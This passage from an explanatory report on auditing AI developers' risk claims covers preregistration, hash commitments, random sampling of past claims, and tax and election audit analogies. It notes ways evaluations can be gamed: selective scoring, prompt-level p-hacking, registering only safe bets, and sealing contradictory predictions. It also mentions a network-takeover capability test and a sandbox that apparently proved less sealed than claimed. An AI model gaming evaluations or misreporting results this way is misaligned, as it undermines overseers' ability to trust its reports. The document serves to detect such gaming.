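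They also doubted that they could estimate how often doctors follow the software's advice to skip a laboratory test, because this probably depends on things missing from the medical records. They proposed that the software withhold some of its advice at random, at a known rate. If it withholds 5% of its alerts, each of those cases counts 20 times. This recovered the right answer on average, but withholding a smaller percentage made the estimate less precise.

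Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, tried a different correction, which uses a statistical model of the selection process. Cook measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The program's true AUC was 0.830, and the table shows the average estimates.

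| Who selected the test cases | Uncorrected AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The program itself, by its own scores | 0.719 | 0.830 |
| Someone using its scores plus random noise | 0.796 | 0.832 |
| Someone using other good information about the outcomes | 0.936 | 0.854 |
| Someone using both its scores and other good information | 0.683 | 0.779 |

In simulations, the correction worked almost perfectly when the selector knew nothing about the outcomes beyond the program's scores, but only partly when the selector knew more. A developer looking back at old claims can know the outcomes themselves. The simulated data also followed the bell-shaped distributions that Cook's method assumes, so the method may do worse on real data.

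Even when its assumptions hold, a correction can be too imprecise to use. In the cancer example, each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten patients. If those biopsies had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom got the definitive test. The corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.577 and 0.860. A study that gave the definitive test to everyone would be about as precise with 100 people.

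This matters for AI safety because serious failures are rare. In one cervical cancer study that Cronin and Vickers re-examined, researchers found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. A monitor's corrected detection rate could fall just as much if staff found one serious failure among the unflagged transcripts.

### What a reader can do without more outcomes

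Readers can still calculate the worst-case bounds and test how much a conclusion depends on the selection. The statistician John Copas recommended the second approach for published studies. His method recalculates the effect for different amounts of selection instead of giving a single corrected effect. Cochrane reports that Copas's analysis of research on second-hand smoke and lung cancer suggested that publication bias might explain some of the link.

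A reader can correct the developer's apparent odds of 7 to 1 by dividing them by an assumed ratio of the scoring rate for hits to the scoring rate for misses. If the developer was between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to score a hit as a miss, the true hit rate is between 64% and 82%. People can disagree about which ratios are plausible, but they can see how much the answer depends on the ratio.

Readers can also look for signs of selection. If a register shows that a developer scored most of the claims due before a serious incident but few of those due just after it, the difference needs explaining. Another check adapts a test by John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos that compares the number of statistically significant studies with the number expected. Suppose the developer gave each of its 200 claims a probability of 70% and scored 96 of them. About 67 of the 96 should be hits, give or take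 four or five. If the claims were independent and the probabilities correct, the chance of 84 or more hits would be less than 1 in 5,000.

This would be a good reason to ask for the other 104 outcomes, but it would not prove selective scoring. The developer might have been too cautious in its forecasts, or many of its claims might have depended on the same event. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023) note a similar limitation in medicine in *ROB-ME*. Existing methods help reviewers assess whether results are missing, but not how much the missing results affect the conclusion. Cochrane has since added their tool for judging that risk to its handbook.

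A developer can also defeat the check by overstating its confidence. If it had given every claim a probability of 87.5%, a reader would expect exactly 84 hits among the 96 scored claims, and nothing would look wrong.

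## Does registering claims in advance prevent selective scoring?

Statistical corrections require assumptions about how a developer chose which claims to score. *Preregistration* requires fewer, because the developer writes down and dates a claim, its test and its scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome. This makes it hard to reword the claim or change the test afterwards. However, the developer can still withhold the result or register only safe claims.

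### What an entry has to fix

A registered claim is only useful if a stranger could grade it. Suppose a developer has tested its new model on practice computer networks and concluded that the model can't reliably take one over. It could register this invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will take control of an unfamiliar practice network in at most 2 of 50 attempts |
| Probability | 90% |
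| Model version | The build on sale from 1 March 2027, identified by a code calculated from its contents, with its filters on |
| Dates | Registration on 1 March 2027, test from 1 to 14 September, result due by 1 October whatever it is |
| Data source | Full logs of ten attempts on each of five networks, which an outside evaluator builds after 1 March |
| Resolution rule | An attempt succeeds if the model copies a file that only an administrator can open. A refusal counts as a failed attempt. If the network crashes, the evaluator repeats the attempt and counts only the repeat. The claim is void if the evaluator can't complete all 50 |
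| Scorer | The outside evaluator; a second one, who hasn't seen the probability, regrades ten random attempts |
| Earlier tests | Three trial runs on older networks, with no successes |

If the model succeeds three times, the claim fails. Without the rule about crashes, the developer could then look for a successful attempt that involved a crash and throw it out. Without the version code, the developer could say that customers now use a different model.

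The last row follows a suggestion in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) that researchers disclose how many versions of a test they tried before registering one. If a developer tries 15 kinds of network and registers the one its model performed worst on, its prediction is easy to get right.

Vaccaro shows how much such choices can matter with an experiment on anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Combining nine AI models with different prompts, questions and ways of handling outliers gave 2,430 versions. Some showed stronger anchoring than studies typically find in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have defended any of these versions and reported only that one. The experiment doesn't measure how often researchers do this.

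### When the model already exists

If a claim concerns events after a model's release, nobody can know the outcome on the day of registration. But if it concerns how an existing model will do on an existing test, the developer can run the test privately before registering a "prediction". The entry above avoids this by using networks that don't exist yet.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes another solution for research that uses language models as a measuring tool. Researchers register their whole procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the procedure on the first qualifying model released.

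Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models looked for AI-written text among scientific peer reviews from 2020, which should contain none. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the correct answer should be the second day half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as a "hack" if it produced an error of at least three percentage points in the desired direction. About 74% of the hacks on the first task and 73% on the second did not work on the next model.

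The team also registered its own experiment in March 2026. The first qualifying model was Grok 4.20, and six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on it. Some of the original hacks may have been luck, since the food task used only 100 pairs of days and random guessing would pass the threshold about 31% of the time. The method guards against lucky results as well as deliberate ones, but roughly a quarter of the hacks still passed.

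### Evidence from medicine and psychology

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The files held the plans and results of all 74 trials that the drug companies had registered with the agency. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. The companies left 22 of the other 36 unpublished. Another 11 appeared in journals as if they were positive, and only three appeared as negative. Someone who read only the journals would think that 48 of 51 trials (94%) had succeeded, while the FDA judged that 38 of 74 (51%) had.

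Missing trials explain about half of that gap. If journals had described all 51 published trials as the FDA did, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. Favourable reporting accounts for the rise from 73% to 94%.

Both sources cover the same trials, so differences between trials can't explain the gap. But Turner's study doesn't compare registered trials with unregistered ones. All 74 trials were on the FDA's list. Having the complete list made it possible to measure the distortion, but doctors who relied on journals still got a misleading picture.

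*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

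Twelve of the later 25 trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, which is not far from the earlier 57%.

This is suggestive, but anything else that changed around 2000 could also have contributed to the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that the trials used placebos about equally often in both periods, so a change in placebo use doesn't explain it. They also note that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer effective treatments to test. Their tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so registering there could at best have fixed the main outcomes of those trials before the results were known, not before the trials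 began. Registration alone probably doesn't explain a figure as low as 8%, because in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment.

Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration called a *registered report*, in which, before anyone has seen the results, a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

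Vaccaro cites this as early evidence that such reforms work, and the gap is very large. But researchers chose the format themselves, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they already doubt, such as when they repeat a surprising experiment. The format also stops journals from rejecting a paper because of its results, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the articles on all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015 with each trial's protocol or register entry. In 58 of the trials (87%), the researchers had left out planned outcomes, added new ones or changed which was the main one without saying so, a practice called *outcome switching*. The articles correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned main outcomes and included 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

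Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one they received. *COMPare* shows that many researchers depart from a public plan without saying so and that editors often let them. It has no unregistered trials for comparison, so it can't show whether registration reduced switching.

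None of these four studies assigned registration at random, so none gives a clean estimate of how much it reduces selective reporting. Together they make it likely that registration helps when someone checks the results against the plan, but they give little reason to rely on it without such checks.

### Preregistration in AI evaluation

According to *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held workshops for preregistered papers in 2020 and 2021, but received few submissions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 and Gringras's own study are exceptions.

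Gringras tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that turns a model into an agent, using 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. For one benchmark, which tests whether models refuse the right requests, Gringras registered a plan to have an AI judge grade the answers. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword search instead. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). The keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings, because it wrongly counted agents' long-winded reasoning as partial compliance. Because the plan was registered, readers could see that the earlier version had departed from it.

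Scores also varied with question format. On matched questions about social bias, models gave safe answers 94.3% of the time in multiple-choice format and 99.2% in open-ended format. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the difference was almost 20 points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so these gaps reflect both format and scoring. A developer that registers only a benchmark's name can still choose the version with the better score.

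Gringras registered four predictions about particular benchmarks and reports that only one came true. The paper also lists departures from the plan, including an extra model, a different statistical method and a set of questions that turned out not to measure sycophancy. In a second registered experiment, Gringras was supposed to use new questions but reused 600 from the first, and never ran the registered tests. Because the paper discloses this, readers know to treat those results as exploratory.

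*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a general procedure for evaluators with six phases: set the goals, design the evaluation, plan the project, collect the data, analyse them, and report. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, either publicly or privately with someone such as a review board. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

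*PREP-Eval* also addresses evaluators who secretly run a test before registering it. If reviewers can ask for changes to the plan, even small ones, an evaluator who has already finished the test would have to run it again to make them. This works only if reviewers have the power to insist on the changes. Carro and colleagues show how to fill in the forms with six examples. Five use studies that already existed and the sixth is hypothetical, so they can't show whether filling in the forms would have changed what the evaluators reported.

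Readers also need enough detail in the published result to compare it with the plan, and they rarely get it. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the benchmark results they collected lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

### Safe bets and missing results

A developer can follow every rule and still mislead people by choosing which claims to register. In the earlier example, the developer could register only the routine claims, publish every result on time and advertise a hit rate of 90% instead of 70%. The Brier score wouldn't reveal this, because assigning a 90% probability to each routine claim earns a mean score of 0.09, which looks excellent because the questions were easy. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to choose the topics, for example by requiring a claim about every danger named in the developer's safety framework.

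A developer can also register claims and never report the results. If it registers all 200 claims in the main example but publishes only the same 96 scores, readers can see which results are overdue and count them as misses. That lowers its hit rate from 87.5% to 42%, the worst case, so it would do better to publish all 200 results and show its true rate of 70%.

### Proving the date of a secret claim

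Some claims must stay secret until their outcome is known, perhaps because they mention an unreleased model. A *cryptographic hash* lets a developer prove later that it had written such a claim by a certain date. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. A tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

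The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes its claim in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes it somewhere that records the date and that the developer can't edit.
3. Once the outcome is known, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can calculate the file's hash again. If it matches, the developer had written exactly those words by the recorded date.

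The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. Without it, outsiders who knew everything in the file except a probability in whole per cent could hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matched.

A hash shows that a claim existed by the date the hash was published, but the developer could already have run the test and seen the result.

Researchers have begun to use hashes in AI evaluation. *PROMPT* (2026), a preregistered study of instructions for medical AI systems, deposited SHA-256 hashes in a public archive along with its prompts, data and analysis files. A project on Manifund, a research fundraising site, is developing tamper-evident commitments for AI evaluation claims. In late August its author reported the project's first serious conversation about a pilot, which was with a European auditing foundation.

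### Sealing every possible prediction

Hashes also make it easier to use the old trick of making contradictory predictions and revealing only the correct ones. Suppose a forecaster wants to appear to have predicted ten yes/no events, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The forecaster writes a file for each set, publishes all 1,024 hashes under various names, and a year later reveals the one file with ten correct answers. That file and its date are genuine. The other 1,023 hashes look like random characters, so nobody can tell that they came from contradictory predictions.

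The trick fails if somebody counts every commitment. Exactly half of the files have the right answer for each event, so the overall hit rate is 50%. If a forecaster seals one claim of 100% and another of 0% for a single event, one gets a Brier score of 0 and the other gets 1. The mean is 0.5, which is twice as bad as the 0.25 for an honest 50%.

To count every claim, a register has to link each commitment to a verified person or company, set a deadline for the author to open it, and give the worst possible score to any that stay closed. It also has to record how many claims each hash covers, because an author can combine many claims under one hash and still open them separately.

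### Objections

Preregistration takes time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research in which scientists reported more stress and longer projects, although they recommended the practice overall. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators would have to do much of this planning anyway, and that finding a flaw before collecting data saves work. They accept that their procedure doesn't suit evaluations with very short deadlines, which is a serious limitation for developers that test models just before release. Checking results against the plan takes time too. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each medical trial, so at that rate 200 claims would take 200 to 1,400 hours. A single claim should usually take less time to check, because the trials had about 14 planned outcomes each on average.

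Vaccaro discusses an argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues that registration is pointless for AI experiments, because running one can cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro thinks this makes registration more important, since a researcher can cheaply try hundreds of versions and report the one that worked. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because it lets others repeat the final version without revealing the earlier ones.

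Others worry that a fixed plan would discourage exploration. This matters for safety because evaluators often discover a danger by following up something odd. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and so do Carro and colleagues. For example, Gringras noticed that one scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and so ran a new experiment on question formats. Gringras fixed its design before collecting data but still called it exploratory. Registration would be harder for people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, since they have to adapt to each answer. They could register the claim they are testing, the time they will spend and what counts as a successful attack, and leave the individual prompts open.

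The objection about dangerous details is harder to answer. An attacker could use a public entry for a test of biological weapons skills to learn which steps the developer considers hardest to block. The entry could also spoil the test if its text ended up in a later model's training data. Private registration and hashes both keep the details hidden, but a hash is no use to the public if the developer can never safely publish the file.

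For those claims, someone outside the company needs confidential access. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Those auditors could open and score every sealed entry, then publish only the number of claims and the average score. The public would have to trust the auditors' grading, and the auditors would have to be sure the developer had shown them every commitment it had made.

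## How would a random audit of past claims work?

A *random audit* grades a sample of past claims picked by chance, not by the claimant or a critic. AI developers never registered most of their claims, so even auditors with confidential access to every sealed entry in a register would miss them. A random audit can include these claims, and grading a sample takes less time than grading hundreds of old claims. It works even if everyone knows how some of the claims turned out, because that knowledge can't affect the draw.

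Armstrong's random ten from Kurzweil's book were a small version of this. A full audit would have seven steps:

1. List every claim in a fixed set of documents.
2. Apply a written rule for what counts as one claim.
3. Sort the claims into groups by how much harm a wrong one could do.
4. Publish the list, then draw claims at random from each group in a way that anyone can check.
5. Show the graders the claims without the claimant's own grades.
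6. Have at least two people grade each claim separately.
7. Publish the result for every claim drawn.

### Making the list

If a developer has no claim register, the auditors have to build a list from its system cards, risk reports, blog posts and talks. They should choose the documents and dates before reading, and use archived copies because companies can edit their web pages. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors set their own criteria instead of only checking what a company has preselected. Auditors should also set the criteria for what goes on the list, since a claim left off it can't be graded.

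Two people who search the documents separately can use a method biologists use to count wild animals to estimate how many claims they both missed. Suppose one person finds 160 claims, the other finds 150, and 120 are on both lists. The second person found 120 of the first person's 160, or 75%. If that person also found 75% of all the claims, there are 150/0.75 = 200 claims in total. The two lists contain 190 different claims, so about ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both people can easily miss a claim in a footnote. The auditors can also ask the developer and its critics to add claims before the draw.

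An audit needs a carefully chosen rule for counting claims. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested treating "A, though B" as two claims, because either part can be true without the other. In "A, because B", A depends on B, so counting two failures when both are false may be unfair. Another reader noted that someone could predict computer performance for each of 1,000 consecutive minutes, and nearly all of the predictions would come true or fail together.

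Auditors can sample linked claims in whole groups. Suppose 200 claims form 40 groups of five, and the claims in each group are either all correct or all wrong. Ten random groups would give 50 grades but only ten independent results. With a true hit rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, compared with 11 for 50 unrelated claims.

### A draw that anyone can check

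Election officials have had to design random draws that suspicious people will accept. To choose ballots for its audits, Colorado rolls ten-sided dice 20 times at a public ceremony and feeds the digits into a random-number generator based on SHA-256. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) points out that anyone with the 20 digits (the *seed*) can repeat the calculation and get the same ballots, and that nobody can predict the ballots before the roll.

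Auditors could use the same method for the developer's 200 claims. They number the claims and publish a hash of the list before rolling the dice. To pick the first claim, they hash the 20 digits followed by "1" and convert the result to a number from 1 to 200. They repeat this with "2", "3" and so on, skipping any claim already picked, until they have 50 claims.

The auditors must lock the list of claims before anyone knows the random seed. Otherwise, someone could rearrange the list so that the draw selects claims that held up. When Georgia audited its primary election in May 2026, it locked its machine counts by posting a hash of them at the start, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

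*SOBA* (2011), a proposal for election audits, adds that officials should choose the seed only once and could let observers contribute to it. If the developer could secretly draw ten samples of 50 claims and keep the best, it would report a hit rate of about 79% on average instead of 70%.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a formula in 1952 for estimating an average from a random sample, even if some items were more likely to be drawn than others:

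estimated hit rate = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of claims on the list, and the sum covers the claims in the sample. Sᵢ is 1 if claim i held and 0 if it failed, and πᵢ is the chance of drawing claim i for the sample. If Sᵢ is a Brier score instead, the formula estimates the mean Brier score.

The audit uses the same inverse-probability weighting that failed for the developer's own 96 scores. It failed there because readers didn't know how likely each claim was to be scored, but here the auditors set those probabilities themselves. Claim i enters the sample with probability πᵢ. If drawn, it contributes Sᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution over all possible draws is Sᵢ. The estimate is therefore right on average, as long as every claim has some chance of being drawn.

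If the auditors draw 50 of the 200 claims, each claim has a chance of 1/4 and counts four times. On average 35 of the 50 will have held, which gives 35 × 4/200 = 70%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50 × 150/199) = 0.11

or 11 points. The fraction 150/199 reduces the margin because the sample already covers a quarter of the list. The 96 claims that the developer chose gave an answer 17.5 points too high. A random 50 would be that far off, in either direction, less than once in 200 draws.

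The margin depends much more on the sample size than on the length of the list. The table assumes a true hit rate of 70%.

| Claims in the sample | Margin for a list of 200 | Margin for a list of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±19 points | ±20 points |
| 50 | ±11 points | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±6 points | ±9 points |
| 200 | 0 | ±6 points |

A developer with thousands of claims therefore can't argue that an audit would have to be enormous.

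### Grading the sample

The Journal's *Colorado's ballot machines tallied votes accurately, postelection audit finds* reports that teams from both parties "blindly compare" the sampled ballots with the machine results. Graders of risk claims should likewise not see the developer's own grade, because it could influence how they read an ambiguous sentence. Hiding the developer's name would also help, but many claims mention a particular model, so graders will often guess the developer.

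The 12-point gap between the two groups of volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions was about as large as the sampling error for 50 claims. With only one grader, readers can't see how much the result depends on that person's judgement. If two graders disagree about five of the 50 claims, the hit rate could vary by up to ten points depending on who is right. A third person can settle the disagreements, but the auditors should publish all the grades.

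Some claims in the sample will be too vague to grade. Replacing them with clearer ones would bring selection back, because vague claims may differ from clear ones in how often they held. Suppose the graders can decide only 45 of the 50 claims, and 32 of those held. The sample's hit rate is then between 64% (32/50), if none of the other five held, and 74% (37/50), if all five did, before allowing for sampling error.

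### Using the scores that already exist

An audit of 50 fresh claims does not use the 96 scores that the developer has already published. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, described a way to use such data. For postal surveys, which many people never answer, they proposed accepting the replies that arrive and then interviewing a random sample of the people who did not reply. This is a form of *double sampling*.

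For the developer, the auditors would accept the 96 scores and draw 26 of the 104 unscored claims. Suppose 14 of the 26 held. Each drawn claim stands for four unscored ones, so about 56 of the 104 held, and the overall estimate is

(84 + 56)/200 = 70%

The margin of error is about 9 points, slightly smaller than with a random sample of 50 claims, although the auditors graded only about half as many. All the sampling error comes from the 104 unscored claims, because the developer scored the rest.

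This works only if the developer graded the 96 claims correctly. If it had counted four of its 12 misses as hits, the estimate would rise to (88 + 56)/200 = 72%. The auditors could use the 24 gradings they saved to recheck a random 24 of the 96, which would give them a 69% chance of finding at least one of the four errors. Finding any error would be a reason to regrade more of the 96 before relying on them.

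### Rare, grave failures

An average hit rate treats a wrong claim about spelling mistakes and a wrong claim about biological weapons as equally bad. Suppose five of the developer's 200 claims failed badly, meaning that each had ruled out something that went on to cause serious harm. The chance that a random 50 includes none of the five is

150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197 × 146/196 = 0.23

so the audit would find at least one only 77% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of 90. If there were just one grave failure on the list, it would take 190. A sample of 50 with no grave failures isn't very reassuring either, since this would happen about 5% of the time even if the list contained ten.

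In random audits of British tax returns, about a third of people had underpaid, but 2% of taxpayers accounted for half of the under-reported amount (Advani, 2020, *Who does and doesn't pay taxes?*). A small sample could easily miss most of those people and badly underestimate the total.

Auditors should therefore grade every high-stakes claim and use random samples only for the rest. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims are high-stakes and 8 of those held. The auditors grade all 20, plus a random 30 of the other 180, of which 22 hold. In the Horvitz–Thompson formula, each high-stakes claim has π = 1 and counts once, while each of the others has π = 1/6 and counts six times:

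(8 + 22 × 6)/200 = 70%

Without the weights, 30 hits out of 50 would give a rate of 60%, which would be skewed because high-stakes claims are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The margin of error for the overall rate rises from 11 points to about 13, but the auditors now know the outcome of each of the 20 claims that matter most.

As when sorting forecasts, auditors have to judge a claim's stakes from what it stated, not from what happened later. They will probably misjudge some claims. Before July 2026, for example, they might well have classified "our test environment is sealed off from the internet" as routine engineering. Sampling the lower-stakes groups gives such a claim some chance of being checked.

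### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 tax returns a year at random to measure how much people underpay, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The IRS also audits suspicious returns to recover money, but it does not use those audits to estimate total underpayment. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the unpaid tax at $496 billion for 2014–2016, about 15% of what people owed, an estimate based partly on the random audits.

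Henderson and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation. They treated the results of the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the complete set of taxpayers, so they knew the true average underpayment. Each year, a program chose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000 and estimated that average. In the table, "bias" is the average error of the estimates, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the error across runs.

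| How the program chose returns | Money recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly targeted, 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, with better odds for suspicious returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

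Targeted audits recovered more than three times as much money as random audits, but gave a biased picture of taxpayers in general. The bias remained even though the program used a statistical model to predict what the unaudited returns would have shown. Making a tenth of the audits random removed more than half of the bias.

The method in the last row gives each return a known chance of selection and uses the Horvitz–Thompson formula. It recovered nearly as much tax as pure targeting, and its estimates had almost no bias, but they varied so much that a single estimate would typically be further from the truth than the targeted program's. They varied because a return that was unlikely to be selected gets a very large weight if it is drawn. Henderson and colleagues could reduce the spread to 24.5% by accepting $1 million less in recovered tax. An audit of AI claims would face the same problem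 if it put nearly all its effort into high-stakes claims and sampled one in a hundred of the others.

The formula also requires a record of how likely each item was to be selected, because outsiders can't check the weights in an audit without knowing how the selection worked. GAO found that the IRS had piloted a new AI method for choosing taxpayers to audit without documenting some of the method's key components.

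Results from targeted checks are hard to interpret, as British tax audits show. The IFS, a research institute that studies taxes and public spending, reports that revenue from tax audits peaked at £869 million in 2003 and had fallen to just over a third of that by 2009. Revenue fell because the tax authority was doing fewer audits, even though it had got better at choosing whom to audit, so the fall was not evidence that people had become more honest. The random audits measured underpayment directly and found that 36% of the people audited had underpaid, by an average of £2,320.

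Random audits may also change behaviour. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) studied random audits of more than 53,000 British tax returns and found that people reported more tax for five years afterwards. That extra tax made up 60–65% of the revenue from the audits. Only people whose returns had contained errors responded. Developers might similarly word their claims more carefully after an audit found mistakes. The comparison is loose, because a taxpayer who is caught owes money, while a developer with a poor hit rate may lose only some of its reputation.

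### Election audits

Many American states check their vote counts with a *risk-limiting audit*, in which officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. They keep enlarging the sample until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted every ballot by hand. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018) defines such an audit as a procedure with a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong result. With a risk limit of 5%, that minimum is 95%. This assumes that the paper ballots are complete and accurate, which officials have to check separately.

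Colorado ran the first coordinated statewide audits of this kind in November 2017. Georgia's audit of the November 2026 election covered 20 contests. Officials hand-counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, and 99.98% of the votes they checked matched the reported results, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

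Georgia's May primary had both a random audit and a full review. The random audit counted 706 batches and confirmed the winners of two races. The full review analysed images of all 2,081,900 ballot cards, found 159 discrepancies and confirmed the same winners, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). These audits show that random checks are practical on a large scale, although ballots are much easier to grade than safety claims. They don't test how well the method catches a wrong result, because the reported winners had really won.

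Even when an audit samples at random, people can dispute what it sampled from. After the November 2026 election, Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to certify the results. The refusals did not affect the outcome, and one of the Republicans in Boulder County said he was not alleging wrongdoing. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) quotes the Boulder party's complaint that the audit covered only "races won by wide margins". Colorado draws the ballots at random, but Verified Voting, an organisation that tracks election procedures, notes that the secretary of state selects the contests to audit. Similarly, an AI developer could draw claims at random from a list that left out every claim about biological weapons.

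Risk-limiting audits can also save work by stopping early when the evidence is clear. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that a sound rule for when to stop or expand sampling matters more than the initial sample size. Without such a rule, a developer could end the audit after a lucky run of correct claims.

The auditors could decide when to stop drawing claims by using a test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Suppose they want to know whether the developer's hit rate is 87.5%, as advertised, or only 70%. A hit is 0.875/0.70 = 1.25 times as likely at the advertised rate as at the lower one, and a miss is 0.125/0.30 = 0.42 times as likely. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw one claim at a time, multiplying the score by 1.25 for each hit and by 0.42 for each miss. They accept the advertised rate if the score reaches 20 and reject it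 if the score falls to 1/20. Fourteen hits in a row would be enough to accept it, and four misses in a row to reject it. If the true rate is 70%, the developer has at most about a 5% chance of getting the advertised rate accepted, and the audit will take around 30 claims on average.

### Language models as graders

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI models to write 1,499 forecasting questions and to resolve them a few months later. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved the 131 questions on which they disagreed. To measure accuracy, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

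Errors at that rate would have little effect on the developer's hit rate. If a grader got 5% of hits and 5% of misses wrong, a true rate of 70% would appear as 68%. But the same error rate would seriously distort the count of grave failures. A grader that wrongly flagged 5% of the 195 claims that weren't grave failures would raise about ten false alarms alongside the five real cases, so people should grade the high-stakes claims themselves.

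Vague safety claims would probably produce more errors than these questions did, because other AI agents had already filtered the initial 14,073 questions to remove those that looked ambiguous or hard to resolve. The expert voided three of the 100 questions, and the system failed to void two of those, which accounted for two of its four errors. The Gemini agents alone would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was allowed. A grader with this habit would confidently score claims as hits or misses even when they can't be graded.

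The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help. At that speed, one person could grade 50 claims in about 11 hours and all 200 in about 43. Risk claims would probably take longer, since many have no written resolution rule.

People and models can share the work through a version of double sampling. Suppose a model grades all 200 claims and marks 144 as hits, or 72%. Two people then regrade a random 50 and find that the model marked two misses as hits and one hit as a miss. The model therefore overcounted by a net one hit per 50 claims, or two points, so the corrected estimate is 70%. The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 11 for the 50 human grades alone, because it depends only on how often the people and the model disagree. The 6-point figure is itself rough because it is based on just three disagreements. The model should not come from the developer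 under audit.

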